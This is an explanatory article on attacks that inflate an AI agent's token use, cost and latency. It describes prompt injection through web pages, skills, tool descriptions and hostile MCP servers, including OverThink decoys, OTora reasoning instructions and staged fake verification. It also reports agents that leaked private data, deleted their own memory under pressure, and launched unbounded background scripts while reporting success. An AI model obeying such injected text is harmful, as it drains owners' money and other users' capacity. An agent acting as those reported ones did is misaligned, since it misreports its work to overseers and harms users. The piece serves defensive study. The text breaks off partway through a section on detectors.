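# Resource consumption attacks on AI agents

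## What an agent consumes, and what it means to attack its availability or budget

A resource consumption attack on an AI agent makes the agent use far more money, computing capacity or time than its task needs. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. In each pass, the model generates an action, such as a web search or a shell command, and receives the result, and the loop repeats until the agent stops. Each pass takes time and computing capacity, which someone has to pay for. By adding passes or making them longer, an attacker can run up a large bill or slow a service to a halt, even when the user still gets a correct answer and no secret leaves the system.

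Resource consumption attacks predate agents. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to attacks on earlier neural networks, including the "sponge examples" of 2021, which were inputs that raised a network's energy use. The survey distinguishes these attacks from those that extract harmful output or private data from a model. It finds little research on agents, with limited analysis of how an agent's separate parts use resources and very little on its memory.

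### The agent loop

An agent combines a model, which reads and writes text, with a host, an ordinary program that stores the conversation, calls the model and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

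The host first assembles the model's input. This contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may use, a note on which folders and network connections the shell tool may access, the current working directory, and finally the user's sentence. Some tool definitions can come from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting hosts to outside tool servers. The host sends the input to the model's provider, whose server splits the text into tokens, the units in which providers measure and bill input and output.

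The model's first reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request that the host run a function, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The host runs the command, appends the reasoning, the tool call and the printed file to the earlier input, and sends the whole list again. Codex resends everything because it makes each request self-contained and does not rely on the provider's server to remember the previous one. The earlier messages and tool results included in each request are called the history. On the second call, the input includes the file, and the model may request an edit, after which the host sends everything a third time. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. If the user answers that something is missing, the loop starts again with the entire old conversation at the start of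 the input.

A turn is one model call and the tool call that follows it. Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the final reply, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in that span.

Each turn uses several resources at once. The provider charges for input tokens (everything the host sends) and output tokens (everything the model writes, including reasoning and tool calls), often at different rates. Some tools, such as paid search services, charge their own fees. The shell command uses processor time and memory on the machine where it runs. Printing a README takes a negligible amount of both, but the same tool can start an hour-long test suite. Edited files, logs and saved notes take up disk space. Requests and downloaded pages use network capacity, which Bolin treats as minor compared with the cost of running the model.

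Another resource is waiting time. In the README job, a person spends it sitting at a screen. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, and then waits three weeks for the goods. Such an agent can sleep between events and use no tokens, so a long run is not necessarily expensive.

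### Why cost grows with the square of the number of turns

The host resends the history with each call, so the owner pays again for every earlier tool result. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as a short formula that takes only a few steps to derive.

Let P be the number of tokens in the first input, T the size of each tool result and N the number of model calls. Suppose that the host keeps every result in full, and ignore the model's own output. The first call reads P tokens. The second reads P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number n reads P + (n − 1)T. Adding up all N calls gives N copies of P, plus T multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1). That last sum equals N(N − 1)/2, so:

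total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The second term contains N squared, so in a long run it is much larger than the first. Plausible values for a modest agent are P = 2,000 and T = 1,000. With 20 calls, the total is 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000 tokens. With 40 calls, it is 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000, so doubling the number of calls uses nearly four times as many tokens. Most of these tokens are text the model has already read. The 20-call run contains only 21,000 tokens of distinct text, which the provider processes eleven times on average.

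An attacker can increase any part of the formula. If every result in the 20-call run doubles in size, the total rises from 230,000 to 420,000 tokens; if the number of calls doubles instead, it reaches 860,000. Surplus tokens add more to the total the earlier they appear. A surplus of 10,000 tokens in the first tool result enters nineteen later calls and adds 190,000 tokens, while the same surplus in the nineteenth result adds only 10,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured this repeated billing with hostile tools. They also identify a third method, which the formula leaves out: text that induces the model to write long and expensive output.

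Input consumption grows the same way in legitimate runs. The 20-call run above consumes 115 times the input of its first call without any attacker, so a large ratio of this kind means little unless we know how much a legitimate run of the same length would have used.

The input per call can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can hold, input and output together. When the history passes a set size, Codex compacts it by replacing the old list with a shorter one that stands for the conversation so far. The input per call then drops and starts to climb again. Over a very long run, the total input therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls, though each call still uses many tokens.

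### Cached input

Providers reduce the price of rereading through prompt caching. When a call begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for those tokens and charges less. The match must run unbroken from the start of the input, so Codex adds new material at the end and leaves the earlier part unchanged. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that caching saves up to 90% of input cost and requires a request of at least 1,024 tokens.

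Caching does not change the number of tokens sent or the room the history takes up in the context window. The 20-call run still sends 230,000 tokens, of which 21,000 are new and 209,000 are repeats. If repeats are billed at a tenth of the full rate, the run costs the same as 41,900 full-price tokens, and the 40-call run costs the same as 122,900. Bolin writes that with cache hits, running the model becomes linear instead of quadratic, which is a fair description of the computation. With a 90% discount, however, the bill still includes the squared term at a tenth of its size, so doubling the calls from 20 to 40 nearly triples the price.

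The discount is also easy to lose. Changing the model, working directory or available tools mid-conversation can break the match. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex missed the cache because it listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order. An MCP server can also notify the host mid-conversation that its list of tools has changed. If the host acts on the notice, the next call may be charged at full price for nearly the entire history. At the end of the 20-call run, that call would cost as much as 21,000 tokens instead of 3,000. Bolin treats this as an engineering problem, but it also means that whoever runs the outside server can affect what the agent's owner pays.

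### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally protect three things. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Integrity means data and actions stay correct, and only authorised people change them. Availability means a service stays usable for those who depend on it.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives an agent example of each. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tested agents that had e-mail accounts, persistent memory and a shell, and that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Confidentiality failed when a researcher asked an agent they did not own for the text and summaries of recent e-mails, and it returned an unredacted Social Security number and bank account number. Integrity failed when a researcher complained that another agent had named him in a public post. He dismissed its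 offer to remove the name and pressed for more, until the agent had deleted names, addresses and research descriptions from its own long-term memory and daily logs.

In one example of an attack on availability, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each began a file on her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. She did this without breaking into any system, and the agents did not warn the owner about the storage they were using up.

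The researchers were looking for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also did not follow OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. The mail server case is still instructive because each step, taken alone, was an ordinary use of the system.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

Denial of service is the classic attack on availability. The attacker uses up a resource the service needs, such as connections, memory or disk space, until legitimate users cannot use the service. Denial of wallet aims to drain the owner's money, and the service may run normally throughout.

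Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) formalized the second attack for serverless computing in *Denial of Wallet*. A serverless platform runs a developer's functions on demand and charges for their running time. When a flood of requests that would overwhelm a single server hits a serverless application, the platform starts more copies, answers the requests and bills the application's owner for all of them. The paper defines denial of wallet as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances through inflated bills.

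The concern predates the definition by Kelly and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 essay by Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing. Kelly and colleagues point to an earlier report by the Open Web Application Security Project that uses the phrase "denial of wallet", and to rival names such as "denial of capital". They knew of no publicly recorded attack and worked with simulations.

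An attack on a budget can be slow. Kelly and colleagues describe a "leech", a program that calls a victim's functions indefinitely at a rate low enough to pass for real traffic. In one of their scenarios, a competitor uses leeches against a start-up. The start-up pays to serve the fake demand, invests because it believes the demand is real, and is left with the debts when the traffic disappears.

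The attack needs only a service that expands on demand and a bill that rises with use, so it is not limited to serverless computing, although they thought it was. A language model behind a paid interface meets both conditions, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues apply the term to agents too. In their model, the attacker controls only the text that one tool returns and the victim's own host makes the expensive calls, whereas an attacker targeting a serverless application has to keep sending requests or have other machines send them.

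Usage limits change the form of the threat more than they remove it. Kelly and colleagues observe that timeouts, disk quotas and request throttling turn a financial attack back into an attack on resources, because real users meet the same limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents. Surplus work can use up a session's budget and interrupt the task, while in a session without a budget the cost keeps growing. An owner who runs a model on private hardware gets no per-token bill, but the same surplus work slows answers and reduces the number of users served. Whether an attack affects availability or budget therefore often depends on how the victim has arranged payment and limits, and much less on what the attacker does.

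### What tools and autonomy add to a chatbot

A plain chatbot answers each message once and then does nothing until the person writes again, which limits what it consumes. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) say that agents add persistent state, tool use and self-directed control loops. On their five-step scale of autonomy, the security risk rises from minimal for a system that answers single requests to very high for one that plans, acts and learns continuously. The survey covers security in general, but all three additions also affect cost.

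Hostile text gains new ways in. In a chatbot it comes mostly from the person at the keyboard. An agent also reads:

- tool descriptions, which outside servers supply and which the host places in the input before the user's request;
- tool results, which the host appends to the history;
- skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a kind of task;
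- web pages, e-mails and other documents that the agent opens in the course of its work;
- memory, meaning notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions and loads again later.

Planting text in any of these so that the model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. An attack on cost can work without such an instruction. Zhang, Xia and colleagues note that a tool result can have the right format, look relevant and break no content rule, yet still increase the cost of every later call.

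These routes are not equivalent because they increase different terms in the cost formula. Extra text in a tool description or memory file increases P, the starting input, so it enters every call of every session that loads it. In OpenClaw, the host inserts several such files at each turn, including the agent's own operating instructions, which the agent can rewrite. Padding in a tool result increases T. A suggestion that the agent check one more source increases N, which counts double in the formula.

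The model largely controls that number, because the loop continues as long as its replies contain tool calls. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to trap agents in loops, with mixed success. In the first attempt, an agent told to watch its files until nothing changed stopped after about three minutes. In the second, checking the file also changed it. The agent then handed the job to two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. The third produced six minutes of confusion, in which one agent mistook its own messages for a twin's. In the fourth, a researcher told two agents, neither of them the researcher's own, to answer each other's posts. They did so for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that drove the exchange. The background scripts in the second attempt matter as much as the hour-long exchange, because they use the owner's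 processor without calling the model, and a token count would miss them.

The damage an attack can do depends on the agent's authority over real resources. A chatbot that receives a bad instruction can at worst write a long answer. The agents in the experiment could install software, start processes, write to a 20-gigabyte disk and send mail, and some had administrator rights. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and connections a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

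The last difference is that an agent may run with no one watching. A person who sees an agent repeat itself can stop it after a few turns, but people now let agents run for long stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching.

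Some runs last much longer. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the agent built a design tool over about 25 uninterrupted hours, using about 13 million tokens. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* quotes an executive at the marketing company about coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours, though this is the company's own account of its successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives better evidence of scale. It reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, but with about three days of agent work for each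 human day, people cannot be watching every run from start to finish.

Some agents now also start without a person. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes consumer products from OpenAI, Meta and Google that keep working after the user closes the application. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, so the owner pays for 48 check-ins a day even if nothing needs doing. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) recommends an inbox that collects events and wakes the agent to deal with them. These events include scheduled tasks, background jobs and webhooks, which are automatic messages from one web service to another. A message from outside the owner's organisation can therefore start a paid run.

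## Making a model think or write too long in a single response

Early attacks on a language model's resources made a single response longer than it needed to be, and later attacks on agents reuse many of their methods.

A model reads the whole input in one pass, then writes the output one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Computing time therefore grows roughly in line with the length of the output. The model stops when it writes a token that marks the end of the answer, or when it reaches a maximum length that the provider or host has set. An attacker who delays the end token makes the same request use more computation.

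### Delaying the end of an answer

The sponge examples that Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021 slowed a network's replies and raised its energy use. One version used an evolutionary search that altered the input word by word and kept the variants that took the most resources to process. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe later attacks on translation systems, in which tiny changes to a sentence delayed the end token until the translation reached its maximum length. Engorgio, which Dong and colleagues released in 2024, applied the idea to large language models. It searches for prompts that make the end token unlikely, which requires access to the model's internals.

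*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 64-token string, optimised against LLaMA-2, raised the model's average reply from 128 tokens to 6,019, or 47 times as many. Plain requests for long replies were much less effective at the time. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes 125 such requests, which the models either refused or answered at limited length. To get past that limit, the researchers had to tamper with the model itself by adding one poisoned example during fine-tuning, which cost less than a dollar.

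These results are now mainly of historical interest, because attackers no longer need access to the model's internals or a poisoned model. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who can only send text to a paid service and count the tokens in the reply. The attacker's program starts with 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into the numerical form of a 20-token prompt. The program replaces each position with the nearest real token in an open model's vocabulary, sends the text to the target and records the length of the reply. An evolutionary algorithm then moves the 20 numbers towards values that produced long replies. Searching the full numerical form of a prompt instead could require far more paid queries, since a 100-token prompt could involve more than 400,000 numbers.

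They tried the method on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and cut off every reply at 4,096 tokens. On four models, a 10,000-token search found a prompt whose reply reached the limit. For the other four, 100,000 tokens were enough. At mid-2025 prices, the most expensive search cost about 44 cents. The prompts transfer poorly to unrelated models. Those found for one small DeepSeek model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from such models, but still worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek R1 data.

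Li, Wang and colleagues measured the damage to a service only on servers they were allowed to overload. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters ran on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. It received ten hostile prompts a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly permit. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so about forty were soon running at once. Memory use on the busiest card rose from 4 to 8 gigabytes, and after the eightieth prompt the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. According to the paper's introduction, its best-known figures, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal and waits up to 100 times longer, came from a different machine that had 16 Ascend processors and received only five hostile prompts a minute.

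Much of the four-card result is due to the server being weak. Lowering the limit to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable. Ten 1,024-token replies a minute come to about 170 tokens a second, so ten legitimate users a minute asking for a page or two of text would have created the same load.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks which lengthen output are largely ineffective against modern serving systems, and attributes this to system-level optimisation. Another ThinkTrap test partly supports this finding. On eight Ascend processors, a 70-billion-parameter model that handled requests in order of arrival collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a detector for repetitive output. A scheduler that gave each request 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue kept the service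 running against a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate long answers and remained vulnerable to several attackers at once. The loss of availability therefore depends heavily on how the server schedules requests. Fair scheduling does less to reduce the bill, since a request that eventually produces 32,768 tokens must still be paid for.

An attacker may not need a search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *NaturalSloth* that harmless-looking requests for impractical and pointless tasks are enough to make models write far too much. They started with examples written by people, then used several cooperating models to produce more varied versions. The requests worked across a wide range of proprietary and open models, and worked better when combined with jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals). Existing defences had significant limitations.

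This is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found two years earlier. Part of the reason may be that newer models can write at greater length. Li, Wang and colleagues failed to attack Llama 2 and blamed its inability to produce long enough output. The kind of request may also matter. Li, Wang and colleagues compared ThinkTrap with hard, open-ended questions in plain language, which often failed to produce long replies, even with an explicit request for more detail. Pointless tasks may work better because, unlike hard questions, they have no answer at which the model can stop.

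### Lengthening hidden reasoning

Providers often hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so a user who receives a short, correct answer may not know how long that reasoning was. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) exploits this by placing an unrelated problem, a decoy, in a web page or document that the model will read while answering someone else's question. The attacker sends no request to the application itself. The company that runs the application usually pays for the extra reasoning, because users tend to have free access or a flat subscription.

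In the first of the attack's four steps, the attacker chooses a type of problem that produces long reasoning. These problems aren't always hard for people. Averaged over three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because each check can prompt them to go back and try again. Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which are problems about choosing actions to earn the highest total reward over time.

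The attacker then improves the decoy by having a language model write variants, measuring how many reasoning tokens each one causes, and using the best as examples for the next round. In the third step, the attacker adds instructions that give the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy while leaving almost no trace of it in the answer. Simply telling the model to solve a problem and hide the result tends to fail because the model ignores the instruction.

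Finally, the attacker inserts the decoy into the source. A general-purpose decoy can go into any page, while a tailored one refers to the page's subject and makes important information appear to depend on solving the decoy. On 50 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions, an optimised and tailored decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens, a 27.7-fold increase by Kumar and colleagues' count. Accuracy stayed at 86%.

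They tested the general-purpose version more widely, on nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The largest increase was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On FreshQA, the same model's increase was only 13-fold, almost entirely because its baseline was higher. Without the decoy, o1 used 160 reasoning tokens per SQuAD question and 570 per FreshQA question; with it, the totals were 7,440 and 7,150. On three sets of longer puzzles, o1 used between 7,300 and 7,700 tokens with the decoy, an increase of only six- to tenfold. The decoy adds roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens whatever the user asks, so a large multiple is often due mainly to an easy question that would otherwise take few tokens.

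The attack had little effect on some models. For example, DeepSeek R1's reasoning on one set of puzzles grew only from 440 to 600 tokens. Accuracy usually rose or fell by a few points, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries and Grok's from 100% to 90% on SQuAD. The claim that answers stay correct is therefore true for most combinations of model and task.

Later models were no more resistant. When attacked on FreshQA questions, o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 used 3,610. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used 1,710, and its Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900.

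Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in README files, program code and skills for three coding agents. Poisoned skills had the greatest effect, raising reasoning tokens 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. The resulting programs still passed every test. In Codex, ordinary output also rose from 2,657 to 9,929 tokens. The agents had written extra files to solve the decoy, so the attack also created work outside the model's reasoning.

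Three commercial or open detectors of unsafe prompts, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, had no effect on the attack. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text reduced the extra reasoning. A general-purpose decoy then produced half the normal number of reasoning tokens, and a tailored one produced 1.5 times the normal number. Filtering out irrelevant text stopped the tailored decoy, but the general-purpose one still increased reasoning tokens sixfold.

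Kumar and colleagues call these defences largely ineffective because accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to between 30% and 50% with paraphrasing or with filtering of the tailored decoy, and to zero with filtering of the general-purpose decoy. These figures deserve caution because the same comparison gives 100% accuracy for a model under attack with no defence, far above its 60% on clean text, and includes no run in which a defence processes clean text. Paraphrasing does better on token counts, which are more informative.

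### Overthinking and drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues classify all these threats by their effect on the model's output, regardless of the attacker's method. In "overthinking", the extra text stays relevant to the task and the model can still stop normally, but much of the text is redundant. In "unbounded drift", the output no longer follows the task or the model can no longer stop normally, often repeating itself in a loop. They classify OverThink as overthinking and Engorgio as drift. When a response shows both, they classify it by the mechanism that mainly prolongs it.

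ThinkTrap is harder to classify. The survey lists it under overthinking, but an optimiser builds its prompts token by token, which leaves hardly any task for the reply to stay relevant to. Li, Wang and colleagues also describe models entering self-reinforcing loops. Their results with the repetition detector, however, fit the survey's choice. The detector looked for recurring four-token sequences and gave little protection, because the replies repeated ideas more than exact words. Such a detector can catch a simple loop but will miss a long and varied line of useless reasoning.

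### The ceiling on one response

However an attack prolongs a response, the response cannot exceed the maximum length of one completion, the text a model produces in a single call. If that maximum is L tokens and an ordinary answer takes a tokens, an attacker can multiply the output by at most L/a. For an ordinary answer of 128 tokens, the greatest increase is 32-fold with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 256-fold with a limit of 32,768. Even a response of 32,768 tokens costs only about 33 cents at $10 per million output tokens, the mid-2025 price of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

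An agent run contains many completions, and each has its own limit. A run of n completions can produce up to n·L output tokens. Twenty completions of 32,768 tokens make 655,360 tokens, or $6.55 at the same price. If an ordinary run has k completions of a tokens each, the greatest possible increase in output is:

(n/k) · (L/a)

If an attacker only lengthens the completions, n stays equal to k. The run uses more resources than a single response would, but the ratio still can't exceed L/a. Adding completions can keep raising the ratio past that limit until the host or the model ends the run or the budget runs out.

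Long completions also increase the input when the host keeps them in the history, as Codex does with reasoning. If each of 20 completions reaches 4,096 tokens, the model writes 81,920 tokens in total. By the formula for repeated history, it also rereads 4,096 × 190 = 778,240 tokens in later calls, more than nine times what it wrote. If each completion instead reached a limit of 32,768 tokens, the history would exceed 600,000 tokens before the last call, and many hosts would have to compact it first.

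### Carrying long reasoning into an agent

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on agents in which a single piece of hostile text lengthens several turns. The paper adds that the attacker should want the agent to succeed at its task, because a wrong action may cause the host to stop the run or hand it to a person, ending the consumption early.

Li, Mu and colleagues split the attack into a short string and a longer text on a web page that the attacker controls, because the places where an attacker can insert the string are often too small or unreliable for a long text. The string, placed in an instruction template or in something the agent reads, leads the agent to open the page. The page contains one difficult problem for the agent to work on immediately and a lasting instruction about how to reason. The instruction stays in the history, so it can lengthen the agent's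 reasoning long after the agent has left the page.

To find an effective page, a search program runs the whole agent on each candidate and adds three scores with equal weight. One score is the average increase in reasoning per turn, from turn τ, when the agent reads the page, to the last turn T:

S = (RTI_τ + … + RTI_T) / (T − τ + 1)

Here RTI is the increase in reasoning tokens at a given turn. Another score measures whether the agent still completes its task. The last is the negative of the variance in S between repeated runs, so pages that work consistently score higher. Each round tests 12 candidates, and a search lasts 25 to 30 rounds. If the agent runs three times on each candidate to measure the variance, one search needs roughly a thousand runs, which costs far more than ThinkTrap's few cents.

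The experiments used a simulated online shop and sets of e-mail and operating-system tasks. With full access to LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, the short string made the agent open the page in 89% to 95% of attempts. With only a paying customer's access to Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long out of date, the rate was 39% to 58%. The higher range is uncertain, because a separate comparison on LLaMA and the shop gives 74% for the same method.

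In attempts where the agent opened the page, LLaMA took 325 seconds over a shopping task instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while its accuracy went from 95% to 96.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo took 170 seconds instead of 18 and used 5.1 times as many tokens. Li, Mu and colleagues estimate overall success by multiplying the rate at which the agent opens the page by the rate at which the hostile text takes effect. For strings placed in material the agent reads while shopping, that gives about 87% for LLaMA and 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

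The lasting instruction seems to affect how often the attack works more than how much it lengthens reasoning. A decoy adapted from OverThink, without that instruction, increased LLaMA's reasoning slightly more, by a factor of 10.2, but took effect in only 60% of cases, compared with 92% for the full method. Because S in the scoring formula is an average per turn, a page that doubles the number of turns scores no higher in the search. OTora therefore mainly lengthens each completion, whereas a hostile tool that keeps requesting further checks can increase the number of completions.

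## A tool that demands needless verification, in a simulator and in a deployed agent

The most direct way to add completions is to make an agent repeat itself. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added text to the user's request instructing the agent to drop its task and keep repeating its last action. The agent then loops until it reaches the host's iteration limit. A second version directed the agent to do something harmless but irrelevant.

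The researchers ran 144 test cases in an emulator, where a language model simulated more than 300 tools. Agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 15.3% of their tasks without an attack, 59.4% with the loop instruction and 26.4% with the irrelevant action. The loop instruction raised failures from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude-2. All three models are long out of date, but later studies of loop attacks still cite the paper, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025.

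Zhang, Tan and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheet files, and found that success depended heavily on where the loop instruction was placed. In the user's own request, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the Gmail agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts when placed in an incoming e-mail, and never when placed in a spreadsheet file. Shapira and colleagues cite the paper for a success rate above 80%, but that rate applies only to an attacker who can write into the user's request, not to one who can only send the owner an e-mail.

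An attack here counts as successful if the task fails, mostly as judged by the agents themselves, and this measure doesn't include tokens, time or money. A looping agent may not cost much if the host allows only a few iterations, and a user who gets no answer has an obvious reason to investigate. A task-preserving attack inflates consumption while the agent still completes the task correctly, so the user has less cause for suspicion. OverThink did this within a single response, and *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) spread the extra consumption over several.

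### How the tool withholds its result

The attacker controls only one MCP server and leaves the user's request, the model and the host unchanged. The server behaves normally until the agent picks its tool for a legitimate reason, such as converting a currency.

With an ordinary server, a conversion takes two completions, one for a short tool call and one for the answer. The hostile server's tool has the same name and does the same conversion, but its description lists two extra inputs for every call: a stage number and a long sequence of numbers labelled a calibration. The sequence's only purpose is to make the model write more.

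On the first call, the model writes out the whole sequence for stage one. The server checks it and replies that the procedure is under way and that stage two is next. If the model has shortened the sequence, for instance with an ellipsis, the server reports an error and asks for the same stage again, which adds a call. After the last stage, the server returns the same sum that an ordinary server would have returned immediately, and the agent gives the user a correct answer.

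Zhou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the wording of the tool's descriptions and messages, τ the run that results, and C(τ) the number of output tokens the model writes during that run. The attacker looks for the wording θ that will

maximise E[C(τ)], subject to P(success) ≥ p_min

The average E covers requests for which the agent would have used the tool anyway. Success means the final answer achieves the user's goal, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. This minimum forces the procedure to end and return the result. Otherwise, the best solution would be an endless loop like those in *Breaking Agents*.

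A program uses Monte Carlo tree search to find wordings that models will comply with. It starts from a human-written template, has a language model make one small change at a time, tries each new version on a few tasks, and runs more trials on the promising ones. It first looks for wordings that get the agent to go through the stages in order, and only then for wordings that get it to write longer text.

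The search matters more for the attack's reliability than for how many tokens it consumes. On one of the two test sets, the hand-written template alone made Llama 3.3 write 71,032 tokens per request, compared with 81,830 after the search. For Qwen3, token use rose more, from 37,425 to 65,273, and the share of requests on which the attack worked and the answer was correct rose from 51.3% to 80.5%.

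### Results in the simulator

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiments in a simulator they made by modifying qwen-agent, an open-source agent framework. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek variant of Llama, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large, Seed 32B and GLM-4.5-Air, running all six models on their own server with eight H200 graphics cards. The tasks were 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two public test sets for tool use. Each request needed a single tool, and the simulated tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data. Each completion could be at most 16,384 tokens long.

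Four of the twelve combinations of model and test set show the range of results:

| Model and test set | Output tokens, ordinary | Output tokens, attacked | Factor | Correct without attack | Attack worked and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
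| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Most of the variation in the factor comes from the baseline. Across the twelve combinations, average output under attack varied less than twofold, from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, while ordinary output varied about fifteenfold, from 87 to 1,298. The combination with the largest factor, 658, had the lowest output under attack, and the one with the smallest factor, 65.5, had the second highest. An ordinary run in the combination with the largest factor averaged 87 tokens, hardly more than a short tool call and a one-sentence answer. At $10 per million output tokens, that run costs less than a tenth of a cent, while the attacked run costs 57 cents.

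The size of the attacked runs depends a lot on the settings. The researchers gave a rival attack six tool calls to make the comparison with the hostile server fair, and six completions at the limit total 98,304 tokens. The averages under attack are between 58% and 92% of that. More stages would presumably have produced a larger factor, at least until the run filled the model's context window of 131,072 tokens.

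Llama scored 96.2% on ToolBench under attack and 98.1% without it, the strongest evidence for the claim that the agent still completes the user's task. Across all twelve combinations, the gap was between 2 and 19 points. These gaps probably overstate the harm to the user's task, because the score under attack counts only runs in which the agent both went through the stages and answered correctly. A run in which the agent ignored the scheme but answered correctly therefore lowers the score.

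Zhou and colleagues treat input growth as a secondary effect and leave it out of their objective, but it can be large. Llama's average run contains six sequences of about 13,600 tokens each. If the host keeps them all in the history, the formula for repeated history gives roughly 286,000 extra input tokens.

The attack also increased the server's energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. In the worst case, Llama on ToolBench, it rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The server keeps intermediate results for all the text it is processing in a part of its graphics memory called the KV cache. At their peak, ordinary runs typically filled less than 1% of this cache, while attacked runs filled 35% to 74%, which leaves less room for other users' requests.

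To measure the effect on those users, the researchers ran a legitimate job alongside the attack on the same server. The job slowed by about half on average, and by 35% to 66% depending on the model and test set. With Seed on ToolBench, its throughput fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens a second. An OverThink attack adapted to the same tasks slowed the job much less. But the server was handling 25 requests at once, all from the set under attack. A shared service would lose far less speed if only a few customers had the hostile tool installed.

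### What filters and monitors noticed

The attack evaded every detector in the study. One was a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the garbled strings that automatic searches for hostile prompts often produce. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any ordinary tool description, and the hostile server's plain-English messages scored well below it. This threshold is lenient because one odd description among the legitimate tools can raise it, but the messages' average scores were so low that a stricter threshold would probably have done little better.

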